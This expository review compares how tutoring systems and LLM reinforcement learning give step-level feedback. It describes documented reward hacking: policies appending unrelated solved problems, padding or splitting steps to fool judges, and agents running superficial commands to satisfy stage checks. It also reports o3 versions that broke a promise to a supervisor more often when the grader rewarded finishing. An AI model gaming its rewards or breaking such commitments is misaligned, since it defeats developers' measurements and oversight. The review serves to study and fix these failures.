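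The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two kinds of feedback. In the staged version, the system responded to a student's first attempt with encouragement and advice, but not the correct answer. If the student was still wrong after another attempt, the system gave the answer and explained it. In the other version, the system gave the answer and an explanation immediately after every attempt. Both groups got feedback on the same tasks, so the experiment changed how the system gave help, not the size of a step.

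Students who got staged feedback rated it as more encouraging, at 4.39 out of 5 compared with 3.95, and as better for their independence. They also reported more mental effort. But they learned less, averaging 10.40 out of 20 on the post-test after adjustment for pre-test scores, compared with 11.24 for students who got everything at once, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

Cao and colleagues suspect that some students kept submitting answers to the first stage just to get past it. The staged group made three or more submissions on an average of 2.1 tasks, compared with 1.5 for the other group, although both groups spent about the same total time. A statistical model linked these repeated submissions to a loss of 0.19 points, and the extra encouragement to a gain of 0.22. The two roughly cancel out, so nearly all of the overall 0.83-point loss remains unexplained.

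Even the 0.19 points may not be due to gaming. The researchers counted submissions but didn't observe whether students were guessing, and a student who understands less usually needs more attempts. The staged version also required an extra submission before it showed the answer.

A difference in feedback could account for some of the remaining loss. When students in the staged group answered correctly the first time, the system praised them and gave some advice for further study. The other group got an explanation of why the answer was right, so only in that group would a student who guessed correctly have learned the reason. This makes the experiment better evidence for explaining answers than against hints in general. It also tested students immediately and on fairly simple material, so it can't show whether struggling with the first stage helps them remember more later.

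### Attempts to reduce gaming

Telling students to stop gaming has little lasting effect in classrooms. Baker recalls a colleague who saw no reason to study gaming because students in her laboratory stopped when she asked them to. In the classes Baker observed, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. A remedy that works while a researcher is watching may therefore fail in ordinary use.

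Many tutors guard against guessing by giving problems on a skill until the student gets it right on the first try. But Baker and colleagues point out that a tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and that teachers sometimes move students on to keep them from falling too far behind. A patient student can therefore get through without learning the skill.

Designers have also tried slowing students down. In an experiment that Vanacore and colleagues describe, Murray and VanLehn (2005) told students to use hints only when they needed them and made them wait ten seconds for each one. Students asked for fewer hints, but their overall performance didn't improve. Those who knew least may have benefited, although the sample was too small to be sure. Baker writes in *Closing the Loop* that students tend to respond to such delays by finding new ways to game the system.

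Stricter checks have a similar drawback, because they can penalize honest students. When the designers of the conversational tutor required reasonable answers instead of blanks and nonsense, some students began to answer properly. Others gave up, at least for a while, because the tutor failed to recognize their reasonable answers.

In two other studies that Vanacore's team also reviews, students saw graphs of their own behaviour. Gaming fell in both, but neither study measured whether students learned more. This matters because gaming may be only a symptom, in which case a tutor could suppress it without improving learning.

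The best results came from giving students more work on the material they had gamed. In a 2006 experiment, Baker and other colleagues combined this with an animated dog that looked pleased when students made an effort and frustrated when they gamed. Students gamed less and did better on a post-test than a control group without the dog. The extra work is a plausible reason, since it made students return to the steps they had skipped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the dog's. Such systems also need a reliable way to detect gaming, and Baker describes them as slow to build and hard to use widely.

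It might be easier to fix the lessons. A statistical model based on the features of algebra lessons explained more than half of the variation in gaming, almost six times as much as any earlier model based on students' characteristics. Students gamed more when toolbar icons were unclear, when they couldn't see where to begin, or when hints stated abstract principles. These are correlations from a search through 79 features, so some may be coincidences or side effects of difficult material.

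One finding from that search has since been corrected. The researchers originally reported more gaming in lessons with no story problems, and took this as evidence for adding interesting text. Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues explain in an erratum that those lessons actually had less gaming than their lack of text would predict.

Baker planned to test the approach on a heavily gamed algebra lesson by adding a giant arrow to show students where to go next and replacing some of the abstract hints. In *A Multi-pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*, Li, Zou and colleagues tested a different redesign, which made three changes to the Kupei learning system at once. They found evidence of a possible reduction in one of the two kinds of gaming they had identified, but they couldn't tell which of the changes helped.

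## Models that collect step rewards without reasoning better

A student can game a tutor through its hints and menus, but a policy gets only a number, so any loophole has to be in how developers calculate that number. When a policy exploits one, its training score rises without any improvement in what the developers wanted to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Step rewards create an opportunity for it that outcome rewards don't, because a language model's output usually determines where its steps begin and end. In a tutor like Andes, the designers decide what counts as a step.

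### One judge, four formulas

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried four ways of turning a single judge's judgements into rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model wrote each step between tags. The judge explained and marked every step, then judged whether the answer was right without access to the correct answer.

In the formulas below, y is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps, and k is the number of steps the judge marks correct.

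- The verdict reward is simply y. The judge checks every step, but the policy earns nothing for the steps themselves.
- The step-share reward is 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.
- The selective reward starts from y, but training skips any step whose mark conflicts with the result. It doesn't penalize a correct step in a failed attempt or reinforce an incorrect step in a successful one.
- The global step reward gives each step 1/n if it is correct and −1/n if it isn't, then compares these scores across every step of every attempt at the problem. Each step also gets the scores of the steps after it. This part counts for 20% of the total and the verdict for 80%.

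### Appending, splitting and merging

When Rahman and colleagues used the verdict reward without any format rules, the policy learned to follow its attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve. One question asked how many minutes a woman's 9-kilometre walk takes at a certain speed, including a coffee stop. The policy answered 2.5, the speed it had found for another of her walks, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The right answer was 204 minutes, but the judge gave the response full marks. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The same exploit eventually worked on a simpler judge that gave only a verdict, so it doesn't depend on step marks.

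The step-share reward encourages a policy to split its steps. Suppose a solution has four steps and one is wrong, so its step share is 0.75. If the policy splits each of the three correct steps into four smaller ones, 12 of the 13 steps are correct and the share rises to 0.92, although the error hasn't changed. If the verdict is unfavourable, the total reward rises from 0.30 to 0.37.

The verdict's larger weight gives only partial protection. Splitting steps can't make a failed solution outscore a successful one, because a solution with an unfavourable verdict earns at most 0.4 and one with a favourable verdict earns at least 0.6. But when every attempt at a problem gets the same verdict, the step share alone determines their advantages, despite its smaller weight, as with the mixed rewards described earlier. For example, if half the attempts earn 0.30 and half earn 0.37, their advantages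 are −1 and +1.

In training, solutions did get longer. One problem asked for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270, with whole steps for remarks such as that 97 is "another number in base b". Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16 and later discards it. If the judge catches that error, the reward falls by about 0.01 in a solution of 39 steps and by twice as much in one of 19. Of the four formulas, the step-share reward gave the worst test results.

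Solutions also grew longer with the selective reward, even though it gives no credit for extra steps. Rahman and colleagues found that the judge marked few errors in very long solutions. This benefits the policy because training penalizes a failed attempt only on the steps that the judge marks incorrect. If the judge marks one error in a failed attempt of 40 steps, the other 39 are not penalized.

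With the global step reward, the policy did the opposite and packed whole solutions into a single step. Suppose two attempts are entirely correct, one written as a single step and the other as four. The single step scores 1 and the four steps score 0.25 each. The average over all five is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so normalizing gives the single step +2 and each of the four −0.5. Each step also gets the scores of the steps after it, so the first of the four gets −2. Training therefore penalizes an entirely correct solution for being written in four steps. The judge tried to divide merged solutions into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, and the policy still collected its reward.

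The step-share and global step rewards share a weakness because the policy controls n in both. Palandye and colleagues' length penalty discourages splitting steps. Ma and colleagues' progress reward avoids the problem because an agent can't change a fixed list of checks by taking more turns.

Rahman and colleagues got their main result with the verdict reward, after adding rules about format. In the best-tested version of their method, then, the judge examined every step but only its final verdict counted toward the reward. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers against the correct ones. It was ahead on all six tests, but by only one problem on each of the two AIME exams.

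The judge's explanations seem to have mattered more than its marks. Training with this judge reached 41.1% on three of the tests, compared with 34.0% for a judge that marked the steps without explaining them and 33.5% for one that gave only a verdict. The selective reward reached 44.0% on the same tests, so rewarding steps can help if the formula is hard to exploit. The uncontrolled growth in steps appeared when Rahman and colleagues trained with that formula and no step penalty.

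### A task with a known true score

Rahman and colleagues could tell from falling test accuracy that some of their rewards had failed, but they had no exact measure of the reasoning in each rollout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that provides one. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role, how they logged in and whether the request contains personal data. The model being trained reads the request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

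There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can try them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal set of features that determines the decision whatever the other features are. It then scores an explanation on precision, the share of the cited features that belong to any of these sets, and recall, the largest share of any one set that the explanation cites. The true reward is the F1 score of the two, calculated as for ProcessBench, with deductions for overlong explanations and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues call this score faithfulness. It rewards individual reasons rather than steps in a solution, but the developer faces much the same problem, since a check that takes less computation may credit reasons that did not affect the decision.

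The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, started with a faithfulness of 0.731 on rules it hadn't trained on. After 150 updates with the exact reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the same model with flawed checks, while the program still calculated the true score of every rollout.

| Check used for the reward | Selection error | Final faithfulness |
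|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.21 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.19 | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.45 | 0.714 |
| Exact, with random errors on 15% of features | 0.19 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.07 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Exact, but treats some similar features as one | 0.04 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
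| A language model lists the cited features | 0.09 | 0.865 |

The check in the second row doesn't penalize padding. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites all three gets full marks, even if it also cites every other feature. Late in one run, the policy gave an explanation that cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The check gave it 1.00, while its true score was 0.55. By the end of that run, the check's average score on unfamiliar rules was 0.940, but faithfulness had fallen to 0.667. The explanations had also become slightly shorter, so a developer who watched only for growing length would have missed the padding.

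The check on the stated decision failed in another way. Almost every explanation named the right decision, so every attempt in a group usually earned the same reward, and the policy could learn nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. This was an unfavorable test of outcome rewards because the prompt already contained the decision. On a hard mathematics problem, attempts differ in whether they reach the answer, so their outcome rewards also differ and the policy can learn from them.

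### Why generous judges do more harm

Selection error is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, a check ranks the worse one higher, with a tie counted as half an error. A developer can measure it on sample explanations before any training.

Suppose three features determine a decision. A concise explanation cites exactly those three and has a true score of 1. A padded one adds five irrelevant features and scores 0.55, and an incomplete one cites only one of the three and scores 0.5. A check that measures only recall scores them 1, 1 and 0.33. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly and ties the other, which counts as half an error, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or 0.17. If these were the only attempts in a GRPO group, the true reward would give the padded explanation an advantage of −0.60, while the recall check would give it +0.71, the same as the concise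 one.

Inaccurate scores do little harm if the ranking stays right, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. The check with a missing rule gave much lower scores than the explanations deserved, but the policy ended up about as faithful as with the exact reward. Results were only slightly worse when the check couldn't distinguish between certain features, such as three that describe what a request contains. It gave credit for naming the wrong one of the three, but this seldom changed which explanation scored higher. A coarse check can therefore be safer than a detailed one that overlooks padding.

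Arunkumar and colleagues also found that the direction of a check's errors matters. A generous check overrates some habit that the policy can pick up, such as citing everything, so training makes the habit more common. A harsh check mostly fails to reward good work, which wastes training but gives the policy no particular bad habit to learn. They fitted the loss of faithfulness, compared with exact rewards, with the formula

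$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \times s \times u$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of updates that gave the policy any signal. The multiplier β was 1.81 for generous checks and 0.77 for harsh ones. For the first run with the check that ignores padding, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a loss of 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20.

Harsh checks can also do harm. Random errors on 15% of features reduced faithfulness about as much as ignoring padding did, though over nearly twice as many useful updates. The bigger practical difference is that the noisy check would have given a developer an obvious warning. Its average training scores were 0.52 and 0.35 by the end of its two runs, while the generous check's scores were close to 1.

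The size of these effects is uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula after doing the runs it describes, and when they repeated the work with different software, the multipliers were much smaller. The check that ignores padding still reduced faithfulness in all ten repeat runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. They tested several possible reasons for the difference, but none explained it. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and their main results come from one kind of task.

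On five real access policies, the model that had learned to pad still cited nearly everything. It nevertheless had the highest average F1 of the six models tested, because real decisions often allowed citing that much. The differences between the averages were within the margin of error, but a developer who looked only at F1 would have had no reason to suspect this model.

### Closing the loopholes

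The most direct remedy is to forbid the exploit. Rahman and colleagues required exactly one marked answer with nothing after it, and gave no reward to responses that broke this rule. With the rule, training with the verdict reward was stable and produced their best average across the six tests. But a format rule stops only the exploit its designers had in mind, so a response can follow this one and still split one step into four.

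In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had to fix a reward that models could exploit. They were training models to compare two responses, criticize them and pick the better one. A model can guess the right choice half the time, so they also rewarded it for making the same criticisms as people had. When the reward measured recall, the model produced far too many criticisms. They replaced recall with F1, which penalizes irrelevant criticisms, but in longer training runs the model learned to repeat the same criticism. They then told the model that compares its criticisms with the human ones to check for repeats first, although they give no figures for how well this worked.

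They also rewarded criticisms only when the model had picked the right response. The same condition would remove the incentive to split steps in failed mathematics solutions, since those would get no reward. The drawback is that step rewards then couldn't help on problems the policy always fails, where it needs them most.

Another option is to use step scores only as penalties. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software and use a computer terminal. They divided each attempt into stages and rewarded the agent for meeting each stage's goals, some of which a language model judged. Agents found they could satisfy that judge with superficial actions. For example, if a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could just run the same test several times.

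To prevent this, programs checked each command for signs of such behaviour and scored it −1 or 0. An agent can't collect points by adding steps, because no step can score above zero. On its own, this score would favour an agent that did nothing, so it has to accompany a reward for finishing the task. The developers also limited the stage rewards so that a failed attempt could total at most −0.8 and a successful one at least 0.5 before penalties. An agent therefore could not make up for failure by meeting stage goals.

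Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without the penalties. It solved 56.0% of the problems on a software benchmark with them and 49.4% without. Training without the penalties also increased the number of repeated commands by 67%, while the model trained with them issued almost none. Since the penalties directly target repeated commands, the benchmark score is better evidence that they helped.

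All these fixes work around a judge's weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens with a better judge. The researchers trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, rewarding answers based on a checklist of criteria for each question. The criteria describe parts of an answer, not steps of reasoning, but a judge can misread them in similar ways. One model was trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, the researchers had three frontier models check whether each model had really met the criteria that its judge marked as newly satisfied.

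On medical questions, the three unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65% later. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a judge's error rate on ordinary work can badly understate its errors in training, when the policy has learned to produce answers the judge misjudges.

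Even the strong judge could not make up for gaps in the checklist. Judges using the checklist preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge, but judges assessing the answers as a whole preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which is mostly what the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

Developers can also test a judge before they use it. Arunkumar and colleagues expected problems with the language model in the last row of their table, because the scores it gave at the start of training were too high. But it usually ranked padded, incomplete and wrong explanations correctly when they tested it, and training with it went well. The task was fairly easy, since the model only had to list the features that an explanation mentioned, and a formula turned that list into a score.

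### Exploits without a motive

Students who exploit regularities in feedback usually have a reason, such as wanting to finish, but a policy can exploit them without a motive. Suppose only one attempt in a group of 16 earns a reward, and that attempt happens to end with an unrelated solved problem. GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, so training makes such endings more common, even if nothing in the model represents the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. The model could have learned this as a narrow habit, without reasoning about how its work is scored.

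Training might also teach a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This would earn reward on almost any task, whereas appending a solved problem works only with certain judges. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking and tries to measure it. This is difficult because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

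The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy uses the compact form much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and change its behavior.

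They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions on average sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

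In another experiment, the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed for the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
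| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so documents indicating that the grader rewarded finishing changed its behavior little. Most of the gap arose because the copy shown documents indicating that the grader rewarded honesty broke its promise much less often. A developer who tested only that copy would have found that it nearly always kept its promise.

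These comparisons follow a single run, so they can't show whether rewarding steps would teach reward-seeking faster than rewarding outcomes. But they suggest that exploits and reward-seeking are connected. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour on the list-building choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. Neither model had been trained on that choice, so learning to exploit one reward may make a model more responsive to graders' apparent preferences on other tasks.

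## Adjusting how fine the feedback is

Feedback on steps takes time or computation, and learners can exploit it, which is a reason to give it only where it helps. A student who can't start the Porsche problem may need help with every step, but after a dozen similar problems she may make only occasional slips and find them herself once she knows her answer is wrong. The usual explanation of the interaction plateau implies that making feedback finer stops helping once each piece of work it covers is small enough for a student to repair alone. If so, the amount she can repair alone should grow with practice.

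### Withdrawing help

Tutors often start by giving the student a worked example to read, then examples with some steps left blank, then whole problems with hints and feedback, and finally problems to solve alone. This gradual withdrawal of help is called fading. In the Porsche problem, the tutor might first show every step, then leave the average velocity blank, then leave the whole solution to the student.

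*Investigating Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System through Randomized Controlled Experiments* (Razzaq, 2009) describes two experiments on fading worked examples. In the first, tutored problems gradually replaced worked examples on the same schedule for every student, and students learned more than from tutored problems alone. In the second, the tutor withdrew worked examples only as students' own explanations showed that they understood, and this seemed to work better than a fixed schedule. Both experiments faded the worked examples rather than the feedback, so they support withdrawing help but don't show that feedback should become coarser.

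*Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) says that tutoring systems can use the time spent on each step, the share of correct steps and the number of hints requested to decide when a student needs help. It also describes hints that point several steps ahead instead of giving the next step. These hints made students with more prior knowledge more efficient, but slightly increased the mental load on weaker students.

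Students can also decide for themselves when to get hints. In a small experiment with 61 students, Razzaq compared hints that appeared after a wrong answer with hints that students had to request. Students gained an average of 13 percentage points when they controlled the hints, compared with 4 when the hints appeared automatically. But Tithi and colleagues note that some students avoid hints even when they need them, so a tutor can't rely on requests alone.

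### Steps for weaker students, whole solutions for stronger ones

Razzaq's main experiments used ASSISTments, the online homework system mentioned earlier. Students first try a whole problem. If they get it wrong, the system can split it into smaller questions that they must answer one at a time. The feedback is therefore coarse until a student makes a mistake, and the experiments tested whether every student should then switch to steps.

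In one study, 366 eighth-graders solved problems on linear equations, such as finding where the line y = (3/4)x − 2 crosses the vertical axis. One group worked through the steps after a mistake, another could ask for hints, and a third got no feedback until the end, when they saw complete solutions. Students in regular classes did best with steps, while those in honours classes did best with complete solutions. Razzaq estimates that weaker students did 0.27 standard deviations better with steps than with solutions, and that stronger students did 0.4 better with solutions than with steps, though the second result was not significant by the usual standard.

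The groups also differed in when they got help, since only the third had to wait. In a later experiment, students saw solutions immediately and had 20 minutes with each method. On one of the two topics, they completed an average of 16.6 problems with solutions and 11.6 with steps.

| Students | Gain with steps | Gain with complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 34 with lower scores on a practice state test | 19 points | 8 points |
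| 44 with higher scores | 11 points | 15 points |

The pattern is the same as before, but the evidence is weak. Neither group's difference was significant (p = 0.12 and p = 0.5), nor was the difference between the groups (p = 0.097). The pattern may have arisen because weaker students spent an average of only 12 seconds reading a solution, compared with 31 seconds for stronger students. Answering questions about each step may have made weaker students pay attention to material they would otherwise have skimmed.

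However, strong students don't always do better with less interaction. In another experiment, both stronger and weaker students gained more from working through the steps than from reading a worked example of a *similar* problem. The stronger students gained 47 points with steps and 22 with examples, and the weaker students gained 20 and 3. The difference was significant for all 68 students together, but not for either group alone. Steps also took longer, averaging 244 seconds compared with 166 for examples. Stronger students may therefore do well without steps only when they get an explanation of the problem they just missed.

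All these results come from comparing different students. Razzaq suggests switching methods as a student improves but leaves open whether someone who needed steps at first would later learn more from complete solutions.

### Choosing by problem or by step

Classroom studies with Pyrenees, the tutor that required one problem-solving strategy, seem to point the other way. They varied how often the tutor chose between showing and asking. In one version, the tutor decided before each problem whether to demonstrate the solution or have the student solve it. In another, it decided at each step whether to give the step or ask for it, and in a third it did both. In all three, it chose at random between reasonable options. Choosing only by problem appeared less effective for stronger students and choosing only by step appeared less effective for weaker ones, while the combination could work for both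 groups.

This doesn't directly contradict the ASSISTments results. Those experiments varied how finely the help was broken up, while the Pyrenees studies varied how often the tutor made decisions. A tutor that makes one decision per problem can still give feedback on every step of a problem it assigns. A tutor that decides at every step might show the student nine steps in a row, which is close to a worked example. So how often a tutor makes decisions doesn't determine how much reasoning the student does between pieces of feedback.

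Zhou and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to improve these choices. Their policy first chooses a worked example, a partly worked example or a full problem, then makes decisions about steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction (Extended Abstract)* reports that this two-level policy was significantly more effective in a classroom than one trained with a Deep Q-Network, a standard learning method. The two policies came from different algorithms, so the gain may not be due to the two levels.

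The Cordillera experiment, described earlier, shows how much the quality of such decisions can matter. VanLehn reports that the physics tutor's learned rules for when to ask the student for a step and when to state it beat random choices by 0.84 standard deviations. The tutor could ask or tell in both groups, so the gain came from when it did each.

### More step credit for surprising actions

AI researchers have tested a similar idea on ALFWorld, the household tasks in which mixing whole-attempt and step credit worked better than using either alone. The best fixed mixture weighted the two equally. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced GACA, a method that changes the mixture from one step to the next.

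GACA takes eight finished attempts at the same task and calculates two advantages for each step. The first compares the attempt's outcome with the outcomes of the others. The second compares what followed the step with what followed other steps taken after the same observation, such as the sight of the same closed fridge. GACA then measures how surprising the agent's response was, using the probabilities that the policy gave to its tokens. Dividing this by the average for the whole attempt gives a score, c, which sets the weight on step credit:

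$$\lambda = \min(0.5 + 0.25c,\ 1)$$

$$A = (1-\lambda)A_{\text{attempt}} + \lambda A_{\text{step}}$$

Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +0.8, but one of its steps led to worse results than the alternatives and has a step advantage of −0.4. If the response was twice as surprising as average, λ is 1 and the step gets −0.4, so training discourages it. If it was half as surprising as average, λ is 0.625 and the step gets +0.05, so training leaves it almost unchanged.

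The reasoning is that a surprising response often marks a real choice between actions, and that the attempt's final outcome is weak evidence of which action was better. To check this, the researchers took two steps from each of 32 attempts and had the agent respond to each situation many more times. Its responses led to different actions 18% of the time for the more surprising step and 10% for the other, though half the pairs showed no difference.

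With GACA, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed 96.9% of the tasks, compared with 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. When the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%, below three of the five fixed mixtures. So, as with Cordillera, the benefit depended on where the method used each option. The calculation added 0.09 seconds to a training update of about 372 seconds, because it reused probabilities already recorded during training.

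The gain of 3.8 points equals about five of the 128 test tasks, and it comes from a single training run. The researchers also reported the best of 60 saved versions, chosen by its score on those same tasks. They did the same for the fixed mixtures, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't correct the absolute scores.

GACA doesn't fade step credit. Because it divides by each attempt's own average, the typical weight stays near 0.75 however good the agent becomes.

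### Checking one segment

GACA gets its step credit from attempts it already has. When attempts rarely pass through the same situation, a developer may have to sample new continuations instead, which is expensive for agents. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, limit this cost with a method called PROVER:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task. PROVER goes on only if one, two or three of them succeed.
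2. A language model compares the shortest successful attempt with the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
3. The policy makes eight fresh continuations from the point before those turns and eight from the point after.
4. If the success rate is higher afterwards, PROVER adds the increase to the advantage of those turns. Otherwise it changes nothing.

For example, if two of eight attempts succeed, each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 (this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation). If continuations succeed two times in eight before the chosen turns and six times in eight after them, those turns get an extra 0.5, for a total of 1.25.

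The researchers tested PROVER on household tasks, online shopping and questions that require searching. They compared it with a fixed-grain version of Guo and colleagues' segment method, which split every successful attempt in the same groups into up to three roughly equal parts. The table shows average success across the three kinds of task for two sizes of Qwen3.5 model.

| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion |
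|---|---|---|
| Whole-attempt credit (GRPO) | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra attempts to match PROVER's | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Fixed segments | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| One chosen segment (PROVER) | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The extra attempts didn't help by themselves, and neither did checking segments at random, which gave the larger model an average of 59.7%. It therefore seems essential that the language model chooses the segment, even though it never sets the size of the reward. The language model doesn't need to be very strong, since GPT-5.4-mini's choices produced better policies than those of the larger GPT-5.4.

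For the larger policy, PROVER generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO. On household tasks, a training update took 3.7 minutes with PROVER, 3.4 with GRPO, and 6.7 with fixed segments. On search questions, the times were 2.3, 1.4, and 4.8 minutes. Fees for the language model were 4 to 11 cents per update, or at most about $11 for a run of 100 updates.

PROVER also rewards some segments by luck, because it keeps positive estimates and discards negative ones. If the true chance of success is 25% both before and after a segment, the segment still earns a bonus about 39% of the time. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The differences in the table are less certain than they look, because the researchers repeated the evaluations three times but did not repeat the training.

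### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

PROVER can't help when all eight attempts fail, because it needs a successful one to examine. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) focuses on those cases. The policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answers. If some are right and some wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO. If all are right, nothing needs fixing. A process reward model scores the steps only if all eight are wrong.

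Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the solution. From each total, VeriGate subtracts the average total across the eight solutions, then divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first solution, and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. If these were the only two solutions, their opening steps would get advantages of about +1.7 and +0.7. Both opening steps score 0.9, but the first gets a larger advantage because it led to a better second step.

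This formula also gives early steps more credit because more scores follow them. Since scores are between 0 and 1, a policy could raise its early totals by splitting later steps, a weakness other step rewards share. The normalization removes changes that affect every step in a group equally, but it wouldn't remove this one. VeriGate protects against this mainly by applying step scores to only some of the problems.

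The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Used on every problem | Used only when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 24.8% | – |
| One score per solution, from the process reward model | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Restricting the process reward model helped much more than giving each step its own credit, which added only about one point after that restriction. The versions in the middle column used the unreliable process reward model more often, and they dropped the reliable outcome reward whenever they used it. In a separate test, adding outcome rewards to step scores on every problem did not consistently improve results.

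Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, which match the average of the relative improvements on each test. In percentage points, the average gains over GRPO were about 3.0 and 1.6, and more than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one set of competition problems. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only outcomes, averaged 26.6%, so part of the improvement did not require step scores.

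The paper does not report how much computing VeriGate uses. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in the MATH dataset, and after one pass of ordinary GRPO it still failed every attempt on 40%. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model would therefore have to score the solutions to roughly two problems in five, which takes less computing than scoring them all but still adds a substantial amount.

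### What tutors and trainers can observe

Tutors and developers use similar signals to decide where finer feedback is worthwhile, but the quality of those signals differs.

| Signal | Tutor | Developer training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong steps, as the student enters them | Wrong steps, if a judge can identify them |
| Uncertainty | Pauses and requests for hints | Probabilities the policy gave its words |
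| Success rate | Results on different problems that need the same skill | Results of repeated attempts at one problem |
| Cost of a check | The student's time | Computation and fees for judges |

Developers can measure success rates much more easily than tutors can, because a policy can attempt the same problem eight times without learning in between. A student who has seen a solution can't try the problem afresh, so a tutor has to combine results from different problems and may mistake a hard problem for a gap in the student's knowledge.

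Uncertainty is easy to measure in a model but can be misleading. A policy's uncertainty may be about how to word a response rather than what to do, or the policy may be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. Tutors face the same problem with students who have a misconception, since these students may answer quickly and ask for no hints. GACA partly allows for this by always giving step credit at least half the weight.

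A developer can also buy more computation, but a tutor can't add time to a lesson. In Razzaq's 20-minute sessions, students who worked through steps did about five fewer problems on one topic, and the trade-off was probably worthwhile only for the weaker students.

### Whether step rewards should fade

PROVER and VeriGate both withdraw their extra feedback from a problem as the policy learns to solve it. With eight independent attempts, the chance that each method looks more closely at a problem depends on the policy's chance of solving it in one attempt:

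| Chance of success in one attempt | VeriGate scores the steps | PROVER checks a segment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 34% |
| 30% | 6% | 75% |
| 70% | Under 0.1% | 6% |

This is fading for each problem separately. If developers move the policy on to harder problems, the step feedback returns.

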